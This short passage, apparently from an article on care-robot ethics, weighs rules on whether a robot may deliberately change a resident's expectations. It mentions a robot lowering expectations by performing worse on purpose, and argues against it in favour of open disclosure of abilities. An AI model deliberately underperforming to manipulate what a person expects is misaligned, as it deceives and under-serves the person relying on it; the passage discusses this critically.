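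The two sides still conflict over whether a robot may deliberately change what a person expects. A strict ban would stop it from lowering the resident's expectations through bad service, but also from rebuilding her trust, one of the main benefits Tsoi and colleagues hope for. A narrower rule could let the robot correct a false expectation by openly telling her what it can and can't do, but forbid it to perform worse on purpose.
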